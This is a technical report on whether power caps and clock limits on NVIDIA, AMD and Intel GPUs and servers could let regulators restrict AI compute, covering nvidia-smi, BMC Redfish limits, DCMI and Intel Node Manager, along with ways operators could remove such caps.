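# Power caps on servers and GPUs as a limit on AI compute

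## What a power cap does to a chip, and why it could limit compute

A power cap is a ceiling on the electricity that a chip, a server or a whole rack of servers may draw. Nearly every machine that trains or runs large AI models can already be capped. Most of the arithmetic in these machines happens on accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, and most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). An operator sets the cap in watts, and the chip computes more slowly whenever its work would otherwise exceed it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU, has a thermal design power (TDP) of 700 W, the sustained draw that the chip and its cooling can handle. An operator can cap it at 500 W or 400 W.

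Engineers designed power caps to protect circuits and save energy. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) describes one common use, in which large cloud companies install less electrical capacity than their machines could draw at once and rely on caps to trim the rare peaks. A cap might also serve as a compute limiter, a device or rule that one party uses to restrict how much computation another party's chips perform. This use is a proposal, not an established practice, and whether it would work depends first on how closely a chip's speed tracks its power draw.

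### Watts and clock speed

AI computation consists of enormous numbers of additions and multiplications. Each is a floating-point operation (FLOP), the usual unit of AI compute, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs each second. A GPU's computing units run in step with a regular pulse, the core clock, which on an H100 peaks at 1,980 million ticks a second (1,980 MHz). A compute-bound program, whose speed is limited by arithmetic, runs about 10% slower when the core clock is 10% slower. A memory-bound program spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so a slower core clock barely affects it.

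Fröning, Barley and Gausepohl (2026), in *From Picojoules to Gigawatt-Hours*, write the power of a chip as the sum of two terms:

P = α · C · V² · f + V · I

The left-hand term is dynamic power, the power used in switching. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or drains the wiring attached to it, which takes energy that grows with the wiring's capacitance C and the square of the supply voltage V. Multiplying by the clock frequency f, the number of ticks per second, and by α, the share of the circuitry that switches on a given tick, gives the power in watts. The value of α depends on the program and on the data it processes. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) found that power differed by up to 100 W depending on whether they filled a benchmark's arrays with random or constant data. The right-hand term is static power,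 which comes from a current I that leaks through the transistors even when nothing switches.

A faster clock needs a higher voltage because a signal has to pass through a chain of transistors and settle within each tick, and transistors switch faster at higher voltage. On a GPU, the software only requests a core clock and the hardware supplies the matching voltage, as *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, an approximation that *GreenLLM* (2025) adopts, then dynamic power, which is proportional to V² · f, grows with the cube of the clock frequency.

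Suppose a GPU uses 500 W of dynamic power at 1,980 MHz. If its clock speed and voltage both fall by 20%, f drops to 0.8 of its old value, or 1,584 MHz, and V² drops to 0.64. Dynamic power falls by about half, to 0.8 × 0.64 × 500 W = 256 W. The last 396 MHz had taken 244 W. By the same formula, going from 594 to 990 MHz, also a 396 MHz step, would take only 49 W.

Static and memory power shrink the saving. An accelerator's memory chips share the processor's power budget but run on their own clock, and Ujeniya and colleagues found that this memory clock stayed fixed at every power limit they tried. Memory drew roughly 100 to 125 W on the H100 and up to about 220 W on the H200, which has faster memory. If the GPU in the example draws 100 W of memory power and an assumed 100 W of static power on top of its 500 W, it starts at 700 W. After the 20% clock cut it draws 456 W, a saving of 35% instead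 of 49%. The effect is far larger in some workloads. When Ma and colleagues generated text with language models on an H200, a fivefold cut in the core clock reduced power by a factor of only about 1.5.

Real chips also stop following the cube law at low clock speeds, because the supply voltage has a floor. Once the voltage reaches it, power falls only linearly with clock speed. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) reports power measurements across a range of frequencies on four Nvidia GPUs running molecular simulations and a stress test. No single smooth curve fitted the data, but a straight line fitted well up to a transition frequency (near 1,005 MHz for the stress test) and a steeper quadratic curve fitted well above it. The combined fit was usually within 1% of the measured power. Below the transition, lowering the clock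 by 20% saves less than 20% of the power, because the constant baseline remains.

Chips use disproportionately more power at the top of their clock range, so a modest cap saves energy with little loss of speed. A cap meant to restrict compute therefore has to be much lower. On the idealised 700 W chip above, halving the speed would take a limit of about 263 W, little more than a third of the TDP. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) similarly reports that an H100 training a language model under a 400 W limit kept about 82% of its full throughput, the useful work it completes per second.

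### Caps, clock limits, power brakes and the off switch

Several other interventions also slow a chip or stop it, and it is easy to mistake them for a power cap.

A power cap enforces a power limit, which is set in watts. According to the manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool, when the GPU consumes too much power, a scaling algorithm reduces its clocks below the requested level. The chip's speed under a given limit therefore depends on the workload. On an H200 with a 600 W limit, Ma and colleagues saw the heavy matrix multiplications that process a prompt run at 1.5 to 1.6 GHz, while light routines ran close to 1.98 GHz. A cap has an effect only when the workload would otherwise draw more than the limit, and workloads commonly draw less. On the H100 and H200, Afzal and colleagues found that 5 of the 11 benchmarks from one simulation package stayed below the chips' power ceiling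 even at default settings.

A fixed clock limit instead sets the core clock to a chosen frequency or range and lets power draw vary. It limits arithmetic more directly than a power cap because it applies even when a program draws little power, and a chip can perform only so many operations per clock cycle. Power caps have two practical advantages. Operators can impose them on whole servers and racks as well as on single GPUs, and an outsider with an electricity meter can measure power but not clock speed. Some computing centers also offer only power caps. NERSC, a US supercomputing center, lets users cap GPU power but not control the clock, according to Ma and colleagues.

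The emergency power brake keeps a power supply from failing. An external signal, for instance from the server's power supply, makes the GPU cut its core clock immediately. NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons* gives the size of the cut as "a factor of 2 or more". Users don't set the brake to a number of watts, and the documentation doesn't specify an exact clock speed. The brake stops limiting the GPU when the emergency is over.

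Switching chips off reduces their compute to zero. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers unplugging an entire data center from its main and backup power supplies, which outsiders could confirm from its power draw and what they know of its on-site generators. This would also stop any ordinary computing in the building. The paper also considers unplugging particular chips, which cameras or physical inspections could confirm.

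Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object to shutdown on the same ground and propose a graded alternative: small circuits that would restrict a GPU's access to on-chip memory resources. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. They consider lowering clock frequencies effective but coarse, because it slows every kind of work on the chip. That objection is fair, and it applies to any power cap low enough to restrict the chip. But their circuits have to be built in during manufacture, so they can't limit chips that data centers already own.

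### Restricting someone else's chips

A power cap might help when someone other than the operator wants installed chips to do less AI computation, and replacing the chips is not an option or would take too long. That party could be a national regulator or a body set up under a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of states that would locate existing AI chips, consolidate them and monitor their use, with inspectors who at first have continuous physical access. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues more conditionally that governments should keep the capacity to restrain AI development in case they come to judge the risks unacceptable. In the regime it considers, monitored data centers could not carry out prohibited training (building a model from data) but could continue inference (running existing models).

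Operators who cap their own servers' power have no reason to cheat, because they benefit from the lower electricity bill and safer circuits. If an outsider sets the cap to restrict an operator's compute, the operator gains by evading it.

It also matters whether the limiter restricts the rate of compute or the total. *How to not build AGI*, an essay chapter by Aguirre that argues for stopping short of superintelligence, proposes limiting the total computation that goes into any model output to 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which a model produces its outputs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. An H200 has a rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s is the combined peak of about 101,000 of them. At peak speed, those chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in ten million seconds, or 116 days.

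A power cap limits the rate of computation. If it slows every chip in that cluster by 20%, the same computation takes 145 days, about a month longer. An operator with a quarter more chips under the same cap would finish on the original date. Even at 80% speed, the cluster could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. To limit the total, the limiting party must therefore also fix the number of chips and how long they may run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that regulators should use a ceiling on how many chips can work together only alongside measures that track or limit total compute over time. Distributed training keeps improving and may soon make such a ceiling ineffective.

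A power cap that only slows compute can still be useful. Ma, Forzani and colleagues argue that a throttled AI system must either take longer to do work of the same quality or use a weaker model, and that the delay gives time to investigate. A treaty body that wants a pause of some months could value the delay for the same reason. But a cap alone cannot ensure that nobody ever trains a model above a certain size.

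Whatever its aim, a compute limiter has to pass four tests.

To limit AI compute, a power cap must slow the targeted work. The rules in *The Closing Window* target training and leave inference on existing models alone. A cap tends to slow training more than inference, because it slows compute-bound programs most. A party worried about what a deployed model does would instead want to slow inference, and a cap can fail to do that. In much of the text generation that Ma, Afzal and colleagues measured, the H200 drew less than half of its 700 W limit, and no cap they set slowed it by more than a few percent.

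The slowdown must also be predictable, so that a given number of watts corresponds to a known loss of compute. This is difficult because the effect of a cap depends on the workload. Ujeniya and colleagues found that an H100 could still move data to and from its memory at full speed under a 200 W limit, while matrix multiplication on the same kind of chip sped up substantially with every step from 200 to 400 W. A chip may also draw more power than its limit. Running the memory-heavy benchmark under a 200 W limit, the H200 drew about 250 W, although its core clock had dropped as low as 345 MHz.

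Nobody should be able to lift a power cap undetected. On GPUs already in use, however, anyone with root (administrator) access to the server can change the limit with nvidia-smi. The operator being restricted normally has that access and could undo the cap with a single command.

Finally, outsiders must be able to check that the limit is in force. Aguirre wants compute limits to be hard and as unambiguous as possible so that others can verify and enforce them. A limit in watts looks like a good candidate, but reduced power is harder to interpret than no power. A data center drawing half its usual power may have capped every GPU, or it may have left half of them idle while the rest train at full speed.

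## Setting the limit on the GPU itself

An operator with root access can undo a cap with one nvidia-smi command, but only if nvidia-smi was the source of that cap. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs take power limits from three sources and obey the lowest. NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping* lists the sources in the manual for the DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's:

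- The VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board, defines the most power the GPU may ever draw.
- The nvidia-smi tool sets a limit in-band, that is, through the server's own operating system.
- SMBPBI, a message channel that bypasses the operating system, sets a limit out-of-band. The messages come from the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer inside the server that lets administrators manage it remotely.

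The PMU, a controller on the GPU, applies "the most conservative policy" of the three, the one that allows the least power. The rule predates Blackwell, since NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping* for the DGX H100 also includes it.

An administrator can limit a GPU's power from the operating system with nvidia-smi, and the BMC can also set a limit. The GPU follows the lower of the two, regardless of the order in which they were set. For example, if the VBIOS allows 1,000 W, an administrator has set 700 W with nvidia-smi, and the BMC has set 400 W, the GPU is capped at 400 W. Raising the nvidia-smi limit to 1,000 W has no effect, but lowering it to 300 W reduces the cap to 300 W. An outsider who controls the BMC could therefore restrict an operator who has full control of the operating system. However, NVIDIA documents this rule for ordinary administration, not as a defence against an operator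 who wants to remove the limit.

### The range a GPU accepts

Both channels accept only limits between a minimum and a maximum set for each GPU, which boots with a default limit between the two. In the DGX B200 manual's example, the minimum is 200 W, the maximum 1,000 W and the default 700 W. These figures illustrate the format and are not a specification. NVIDIA's manual for the newer DGX B300 repeats them, along with the same idle power reading of 64.388 W. NVIDIA's sample telemetry for the DGX H100 shows a range of 200 to 700 W. The actual range has to be read from the machines being capped.

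The host can't change a GPU's maximum power limit. In September 2025 a user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported that a Blackwell server card stopped at 450 W, although its specifications had led the user to expect 600 W. Requesting 600 W through nvidia-smi didn't help, because the card's own maximum was also 450 W (*RTX 6000 Pro Server power limit of 450W instead of expected 600W*). A low maximum in the firmware would therefore be a stronger limit on compute than a setting that root can change. To impose one on installed GPUs, however, a regulator would need new firmware, presumably from NVIDIA.

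The minimum matters more to someone who wants a deep cut. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* shows a server rejecting a request for 50 W because it is outside the range of 200 to 1,000 W. On an H100, the 200 W floor is 29% of the TDP. The idealised 700 W chip discussed earlier ran at half speed on about 263 W, so a cap within this range could halve its speed, but there isn't much room to go lower. Removing 90% of a cluster's compute would also require switching off some of the GPUs or locking their clocks at a low speed.

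### From the host

Setting the limit in-band takes about a minute. The command `nvidia-smi -q -d POWER` prints each GPU's current draw, limits and allowed range, and `nvidia-smi -i 0 -pl 400` sets a 400 W limit on the GPU with index 0. Setting a limit requires root, according to NVIDIA's manual for the tool, and the value has to be between the reported minimum and maximum.

The nvidia-smi tool is built on the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which other software can call directly. NVML takes power limits in milliwatts, so a script has to pass 400,000 to set a 400 W limit. The manual recommends NVML or its Python bindings for any tool that must keep working across driver releases, because NVIDIA may change nvidia-smi's output.

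An in-band limit is lost when the server reboots or the GPU's driver unloads, according to NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, the NVML reference for functions that change a GPU's settings. On Linux, the driver unloads when the last program using the GPU exits, so a cap can disappear between two jobs without anyone changing it. Persistence mode prevents this by keeping the driver loaded while the GPU is idle, but the mode itself resets to "Disabled" at every reboot, according to the May 2026 edition of NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual.

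An operator who wants a lasting in-band cap therefore needs a start-up script on every server that turns on persistence mode and then sets the limit at each boot. Until the script runs, the GPU has its default limit. This is a small nuisance for operators who cap their own machines, but a serious weakness for an outsider relying on the cap, because the operator can delete the script and reboot to remove the cap without running a power-related command.

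### Through the management controller

The out-of-band route starts at the BMC, which has its own network address and user accounts. Administrators usually send the BMC a request in Redfish, the industry group DMTF's web-based standard for managing servers, rather than write SMBPBI messages by hand. The BMC then passes the limit on to the GPU.

On a DGX B200 the procedure has four steps:

1. Log in to the BMC with a user name and password. The BMC returns a session token, which goes with each later request.
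2. Read the resource called `EnvironmentMetrics` for the GPU. This takes a GET request, the same kind that a browser uses to load a page.
3. Send a PATCH request, which changes part of a resource, with the new number of watts in the field `PowerLimitWatts.SetPoint`.
4. Read the resource again to see whether the new set point is there, and repeat the procedure for the other seven GPUs.

The reply to step 2 contains these fields, with the values from the DGX B200 manual:

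| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AllowableMin | 200 W | Lowest limit the GPU accepts |
| AllowableMax | 1,000 W | Highest limit the GPU accepts |
| DefaultSetPoint | 700 W | Factory default |
| SetPoint | 700 W | Current power limit |
| Reading | 64.388 W | Current power draw |

The example GPU was almost idle, so its 700 W limit was not restricting its power draw. The manual also gives the reply after an administrator has limited the whole server to 6 kW. The server divided its budget among its components and lowered the GPU's set point to 562 W, without anyone setting that value on the GPU directly. An unexplained set point may therefore come from a cap on the whole server.

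NVIDIA's own pages differ on some details, so a script that follows one could fail where the other applies. The DGX B200 manual numbers the GPUs from 1 to 8 and describes the `Reading` field beside the limit as the current draw. *Redfish API* numbers them from 0 to 7 and shows the 700 W limit in `Reading`, with the draw in a separate field called `PowerWatts`. A script is safer if it first gets the list of processors from the BMC and then reads the power draw from `PowerWatts`.

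How the limit is set also depends on the server generation. *Redfish API* documents the interface for DPS, NVIDIA's software for managing power across many servers. On the DGX B200 and its successors, DPS sets a limit on each GPU. On the older DGX H100 and H200, it uses a different part of the BMC's interface to set one limit for all eight GPUs together, as a share of the server's power budget.

Machines that combine processors and GPUs on one module have a power limit for the module as well as for each GPU. For the GB200, which pairs Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's own Grace processor, the example in *Redfish API* has a default of 2,820 W per module and a range of 1,500 to 3,000 W. On such machines, nvidia-smi has a "scope" option that selects which limit to change: the GPU's ceiling, the module's total, or the GPU's base power. Base power is the most a GPU can draw before it starts to use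 power that another component, such as the processor, is leaving unused. Lowering only the base power would still let GPUs run above it whenever the processor was drawing little power, so a party that wants to limit compute should set the GPU's ceiling.

An out-of-band change requires a BMC account with sufficient rights; root on the host is neither necessary nor sufficient. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, from the DGX B300 manual, limits the interface to users with administrator privileges on the BMC.

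Each server model needs to be tested to see whether the limit survives a full power cycle. Lenovo, which sells servers with NVIDIA GPUs, tells technicians to note the GPU cap before they replace a system board and to enter it again afterwards, using the commands in *GPU power capping settings (trained technician only)*. So on those machines a routine repair can remove an out-of-band cap, and an inspector would want to know about every such repair.

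### Requested and enforced limits

Because several parties can set a limit, the GPU's telemetry reports two values. The requested limit is the one set by software on the host. The enforced limit is the one the GPU applies after taking every source into account. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the NVML reference for functions that read a GPU's state, notes that the two can differ and lists the out-of-band interface as one possible cause.

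In the earlier example, with 700 W set through nvidia-smi and 400 W through the BMC, NVML would return 700 W as the requested limit and 400 W as the enforced one. A monitoring script that read only the requested limit would wrongly report that the GPU could draw 700 W. For someone trying to limit compute, it is worse to assume that an enforced limit of 400 W will hold. If an inspector sets 400 W only in-band, both limits will read 400 W, but root can raise the enforced limit by raising the requested one, because there is no out-of-band limit.

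The power limit labels in nvidia-smi can be confusing. The manual's section on GPU power describes the "Current Power Limit" as the one that software requested and the "Requested Power Limit" as the one now enforced, so the two descriptions appear to be swapped. The section on modules uses the clearer labels "Requested" and "Enforced", and defines the enforced limit as the minimum of the various limits. The NVML function `nvmlDeviceGetEnforcedPowerLimit` avoids this confusion by returning the enforced limit.

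An administrator can check whether the enforced power limit is slowing the GPU by reading nvidia-smi's "SW Power Capping" counter, which records how long, in microseconds, the limit has held the clocks down. If the counter doesn't change during a job, the limit didn't slow that job.

### AMD, Intel and the server makers

AMD's accelerators can also be capped in watts from the host, using a tool called amd-smi. *AI Application Benchmarking* tested AMD's MI300X, whose highest limit is 750 W, and found that the GPUs did not reliably keep to limits below 400 W. A reliable cap on those chips could therefore go no lower than 53% of the maximum, compared with 29% on the H100. The result comes from one server model and one version of AMD's software, and a later version may hold lower limits reliably.

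The options for setting a GPU's limit out-of-band, without going through the server's operating system, depend as much on the server maker as on the chip maker. Lenovo's management controller (BMC) accepts commands in IPMI, an older management standard than Redfish. On the Lenovo model with four 700 W NVIDIA GPUs, it offers only 700, 600 and 500 W, and applies the same limit to all four GPUs. The lower limits are meant to fit more hardware into an enclosure with a fixed power supply, which holds four server trays at 700 W, five at 600 W and six at 500 W.

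A minimum cap of 500 W limits compute only slightly, since an H100 lost less than a fifth of its training throughput even at 400 W. An administrator who relied on the out-of-band channel alone could not slow training much, although root on the same machine might well be able to set a lower cap with nvidia-smi. The lowest-wins rule helps only if the outsider can set a low enough cap through the out-of-band channel.

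Lenovo's *GPU OAM power capping settings (trained technician only)* covers a Lenovo server with four Intel data-center GPUs. The server's BMC rejects any cap outside the range of 300 to 600 W and applies the same cap to all four GPUs. Lenovo's newer Redfish interface has a separate power-limit control for each GPU, which can be set to "Disabled" or "Manual". But in Lenovo systems with AMD processors, the control works only for NVIDIA GPUs, according to Lenovo's *GET – GPU PowerLimit properties*.

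Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) builds the Cray line of supercomputers. Its *Node Card Power Management* describes nodes with one power control for the main processor and its memory and others for the accelerators, so an administrator can slow the accelerators without slowing the processor. HPE also tells administrators to check the vendor's documentation for any licences they need before they can turn on power limiting. Because controls and licence requirements vary between machines, a rule that required out-of-band caps on all AI servers could not prescribe one command, and owners of some machines might have to buy a licence first.

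### Fixed clocks

An administrator can also use nvidia-smi to lock the core clock, which limits arithmetic more directly than a power cap does. The command `nvidia-smi -lgc 990,990` locks it at 990 MHz, half the H100's top speed. As with the power limit, only root can set the lock, and root can remove it with `-rgc`. The default locking mode suits a limiter better because it gives the most accurate frequency the hardware supports. The other mode gives up some accuracy for better performance per watt in certain applications.

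NVIDIA's Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, adds a related control. Every GPU has a curve that matches each supply voltage to a clock frequency. On Rubin and later chips, an administrator can shift this curve down by a set number of megahertz, so the chip runs at a lower frequency for the same voltage. NVIDIA describes the purpose as "deterministic performance tuning". The shift must stay within a range specific to the GPU, so it may not allow a large cut in frequency.

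An outsider with access to a server's BMC might be able to cap a GPU's clock out-of-band, which would limit compute better than a cap in watts. A file of NVIDIA code for BMCs, with a copyright date of 2023–2024, contains commands to read and set a GPU's clock limit as well as its power limit. Like the power telemetry, it separates the requested clock limit from the present one. But the file doesn't show that a given server's BMC makes these commands available to administrators, and the published Redfish examples for DGX servers set power, not clocks.

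### Power profiles

Since the Blackwell B200, NVIDIA has also offered workload power profiles. A profile is a preset group of GPU settings for one kind of job, such as training or inference, so the administrator doesn't have to tune power, clocks and memory separately. NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals* describes profiles for the GB200 that reflect whether the user prefers Max-P, which favours performance, or Max-Q, which favours performance per watt. According to NVIDIA's *Components and Concepts*, the Max-P profile for training uses every available power setting at once.

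An administrator can turn profiles on in-band or through Redfish. The Redfish request contains a hexadecimal number in which each binary digit stands for one profile, so 0x7 (binary 111) turns on profiles 0, 1 and 2. The BMC's reply has three such numbers, for the profiles the GPU supports, those requested and those in force. NVIDIA's sample value for the supported profiles, 0x10f98, represents eight profiles. Some profiles have conflicting goals, and if an administrator requests two incompatible ones, the GPU doesn't enforce both.

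NVIDIA's own figures show why profiles make poor compute limiters. In a December 2025 post, NVIDIA claimed energy savings of up to 15% with performance above 97% for critical applications, and up to 13% more throughput in a data center that is short of power. These are a vendor's best cases, but even if they are too optimistic, the profiles are clearly meant to keep nearly all of the compute. In March 2026 NVIDIA claimed that a 500 MW site running its GPUs at Max-Q could fit up to 30% more GPUs. An operator who did that would use the lower power draw of each GPU to raise the site's total compute.

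Profiles could still interfere with a cap set by someone else. NVIDIA describes a 2026 product, DSX MaxLPS, in which operators choose a profile validated for training, inference, memory-bound or compute-bound work, and management software applies it to the GPUs. Software on such a site routinely changes power and clock settings. Anyone who has set a limit there should check the enforced limit after a profile change, and should not treat every change in settings as an attempt to evade the cap.

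### Which route to choose

Operators who want to cap their own GPUs should use nvidia-smi. It can set any power limit the GPU supports, it works the same way on every manufacturer's servers, and a short script restores the limit after a reboot.

An outsider who wants to restrict an operator needs the out-of-band limit, because the operator can reinstall the operating system, replace the driver or start the server from another disk without changing the limit the BMC enforces. Setting the same limit in-band is also worthwhile. The lowest limit applies, so the in-band limit can't weaken the out-of-band one, and it still holds if a repair wipes the BMC's value. The out-of-band limit takes extra work on every server model, and on some models the lowest limit that can be set is too high to be useful.

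NVIDIA GPUs already have one power setting that the host cannot change. According to the nvidia-smi manual, neither nvidia-smi nor NVML can configure the EDPp multiplier, a value that concerns a GPU's short power peaks, but the BMC code has a command that can. A limit on sustained power could in principle work the same way, so that root could read it but not change it.

For now, the two channels are less separate than the term "out-of-band" suggests. The DGX B300 manual explains how to connect the operating system to the BMC over a network inside the server, with no external cable. Someone with root access on the host can then send Redfish requests to the BMC, and only the BMC password stops the operator from raising a limit set by an outsider.

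## Setting the limit on the whole server

The BMC can also hold a whole server to one power limit, which covers its processors, memory, fans and drives as well as its GPUs. An outsider might prefer this to eight separate GPU limits because there is only one number to set, and a meter on the server's power supply can show whether the machine stays below it. But a server limit doesn't determine how much of the power goes to the GPUs.

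Two of the interfaces for limiting a server's power are older than today's AI servers. The Data Center Manageability Interface (DCMI) is a set of commands that extends IPMI, and Intel Node Manager is power-management firmware for servers with Intel processors. Newer servers have Redfish equivalents, and NVIDIA's DGX machines have their own system for dividing a server's power budget among its parts.

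### The DCMI power limit

An administrator sets a DCMI limit by sending the BMC the Set Power Limit command. Intel's *Data Center Manageability Interface Specification Addenda, Errata, and Clarifications* (2010) lists the command's fields. The table decodes an example from Lenovo's *Managing the server power using DCMI commands*, leaving out the reserved bytes. The example uses ipmitool, a common command-line program for IPMI.

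| Bytes | Field | Example (hexadecimal) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group identifier | DC | This is a DCMI command |
| 5 | Exception action | 00 | Do nothing if the server stays above the limit |
| 6–7 | Power limit | A0 00 | 160 W |
| 8–11 | Correction time limit | E8 03 00 00 | 1,000 milliseconds |
| 14–15 | Statistics sampling period | E8 03 | 1,000 seconds |

Each number starts with its lowest byte, so A0 00 stands for hexadecimal 00A0, or 160. Two bytes can hold a limit of up to 65,535 W, far more than an eight-GPU server draws.

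The correction time is how long the server may stay above its limit before the exception action follows. The timer restarts whenever the power drops to the limit or below. With a correction time of one second, a server that drops below its limit at least once a second never triggers the action, however much power it draws in between. Training jobs can cause such drops when the GPUs stop computing to exchange results. An outsider who relies on the exception action should therefore choose the shortest correction time the server accepts.

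The sampling period only sets the window over which the BMC calculates the minimum, maximum and average power it reports. In Lenovo's example, the administrator sends a period of 1,000 seconds, but the next command, which reads the settings back, returns 1 second. Either the two examples come from different sessions or Lenovo's controller treats the number as milliseconds. Treating it as milliseconds would not affect the cap, but it would mislead an inspector who used the averages to check the cap.

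The exception action has four kinds of value:

- 00: no action.
- 01: power the server off hard and record the event in the system event log, which the BMC keeps.
- 02 to 10: actions that the manufacturer defines.
- 11: record the event and do nothing else.

A hard power-off cuts the power without an orderly shutdown, so a training job loses all progress since it last saved its state. Intel compares the limit to a "circuit breaker" that protects a data center's power supply from machines with long, abnormal surges. The command doesn't specify how the server should reduce its power. That depends on the manufacturer's firmware, and some firmware can't slow a GPU.

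Setting a limit does not necessarily activate it. If a limit is already active, a new value may take effect at once, but Intel advises administrators to always send a separate Activate command. The same command with a different byte deactivates the limit. When an administrator reads the limit back, the reply has a completion code of 00 if a limit is active and 80 if none is, so an inspector needs the code as well as the number of watts.

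According to Intel, the setting should survive a restart and a loss of mains power, unlike a limit set with nvidia-smi. Intel intended it as a fixed ceiling, not one to change often. Turning it on or off requires only the Operator privilege, which ranks below Administrator. If an outsider kept the administrator password and gave the data center's staff Operator accounts for routine work, the staff could still switch off the cap.

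Power management is an optional part of DCMI, and manufacturers implement it unevenly. Lenovo warns that some servers might not support the exception actions, such as the hard power-off. The Ubuntu manual page for *ipmi-dcmi*, a free DCMI program, warns that vendors may implement IPMI incorrectly and lists workarounds for machines from Dell, Supermicro, Intel and others. Most of the workarounds fix failed logins and dropped sessions, problems that could stop an outsider from setting a limit at all.

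Oracle's servers offer a similar choice under different names. According to *Setting SP Advanced Power Capping Policy to Enforce Power Limit*, the administrator picks either a soft cap with a grace period or a hard cap that keeps peak power under the limit, then chooses what happens after a violation.

A simple test on each server model would show what its DCMI limit does. The tester sets a limit well below the server's working power draw, chooses the log-only action, activates the limit and runs a heavy GPU job. If the power falls, the firmware can throttle the machine. If the power stays high and an event appears in the log, the limit works only as an alarm. If neither happens, the limit is useless for restricting compute.

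### Intel Node Manager

Node Manager runs on the Intel Management Engine, a small controller in the server's chipset that works independently of the operating system. It has no outside connection of its own, so management software sends commands to the BMC, which relays them. Intel (2013) describes version 2.0, and Intel (2015) describes version 3.0 in a document written for BMC and software vendors.

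An administrator controls Node Manager by writing policies. Each policy sets a power limit, a correction time, an exception action and a domain, which is the part of the server it covers. Version 3.0 has domains for the whole platform, the processors, the memory and the "high power I/O" subsystem. It also automatically creates hardware-protection policies that administrators can read but not change.

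A policy can apply all the time or only after a trigger, such as intake air exceeding a set temperature. Administrators can also set suspend periods, in steps of six minutes, during which the policy doesn't apply, and one period can run from midnight to midnight. An inspector who finds an enabled policy with a suitable limit should therefore check its suspend periods too.

Node Manager brings power down in three ways:

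- It lowers the processors' P-state, the combination of clock frequency and voltage at which they run.
- It raises their T-state, which makes them skip a share of their clock cycles and costs more performance for each watt saved.
- It throttles the memory, so that the processors can reach it less often.

By default, Node Manager uses T-states and memory throttling only if the administrator has also chosen to shut the server down when the limit fails. An administrator can force or forbid these harsher measures, and Intel recommends forcing them only if the limit must hold "at any cost". A limit of zero watts makes Node Manager throttle as hard as it can, however much power the server is drawing, but doesn't switch the server off.

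Brief dips in power are less likely to reset the correction-time count in Node Manager than in the DCMI description. Node Manager starts counting when average power over half the correction time exceeds the limit, so a short dip resets the count only if it pulls that average down far enough. Because of the averaging, the exception action can come up to one and a half correction times after power first crosses the limit, or 1.5 seconds with a correction time of one second.

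On servers with Node Manager, the DCMI commands cover a subset of its functions. A DCMI limit becomes a Node Manager policy for the whole platform, with no trigger and the default setting for throttling methods. An administrator who chooses the hard power-off in DCMI therefore presumably also permits the harsher throttling.

### Node Manager and GPUs

Version 3.0 has no documented way to throttle an NVIDIA or AMD GPU. The high-power I/O domain can have its own power limits, but the only accelerator with dedicated commands for the BMC to use is Intel's Xeon Phi, which Intel has since discontinued.

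Other descriptions of Node Manager are consistent with this. According to Red Hat's *Power Capping*, it limits processor performance through P-states and T-states. *Power & Cooling Policies*, a guide from the server maker EnGenius, describes setting limits on domains such as the processor or the entire system. A later version might be able to limit GPUs, but anyone planning to use one that way should test it first.

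Throttling the processors saves little power on an AI server. In NVIDIA's sample telemetry for the DGX B200, each of the two processors can have a limit between 209 and 350 W. Lowering both from the maximum to the minimum saves 282 W. The eight GPUs in the same sample have limits of 700 W each, or 5,600 W together. If the server had to shed 2 kW, Node Manager could cut only a small part of that by throttling the processors.

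A whole-server limit could still restrict such a machine if the exception action is a shutdown. The operator would have to keep the GPUs' power down by other means, such as nvidia-smi, or have the server shut down each time its power stayed too high. This would suit a regulator who is willing to crash the operator's jobs. Without the shutdown, the limit would slow the CPUs and leave the GPUs almost untouched, except in jobs where the GPUs have to wait for the CPUs to prepare data.

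### Whether Intel still develops it

Intel has stopped selling many of the products related to Node Manager. When trympet, a user of Intel's community forum, asked for test data, a support technician replied that Intel had deprecated Node Manager. The user found no announcement of this and pointed out that motherboard makers still supported Node Manager in their latest products.

Intel announced in May 2023 that it was leaving the server business and passing it to the manufacturer MiTAC, according to Intel (2024). An Intel documentation page also lists Data Center Manager, its console for controlling many Node Manager servers at once, as discontinued. Supermicro built its Power Manager on that console, for servers with Node Manager enabled.

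Intel appears to be maintaining Node Manager on existing servers but not developing it, so a rule for new AI servers should not depend on it. In July 2026 Intel released new BMC firmware for its D50DNP server board (Intel, 2026). The release notes mention the Node Manager settings page only in old bug fixes, such as one for an untranslated warning, and list no new Node Manager features. They also record a fault with NVIDIA H100 cards on the same board, so some servers with data-center GPUs also have Node Manager.

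### Redfish and OpenBMC equivalents

Redfish can represent a server's power limit in more than one place. HPE's Cray systems use the `Power` resource for ordinary rack-mounted servers and the `Control` resource for liquid-cooled blades, so a script written for one will not work on the other. Manufacturers may also add their own fields to the `Power` resource.

HPE's *Standard Rack Node Power Management* explains that rack-mounted servers, unlike the blades, generally don't allow a separate limit on the accelerators. On these servers, the server limit is the only out-of-band control over the GPUs. It applies only when an administrator has enabled power limiting and the server has booted and reached the "Ready" state in HPE's management software, so a server that is still starting up may be uncapped.

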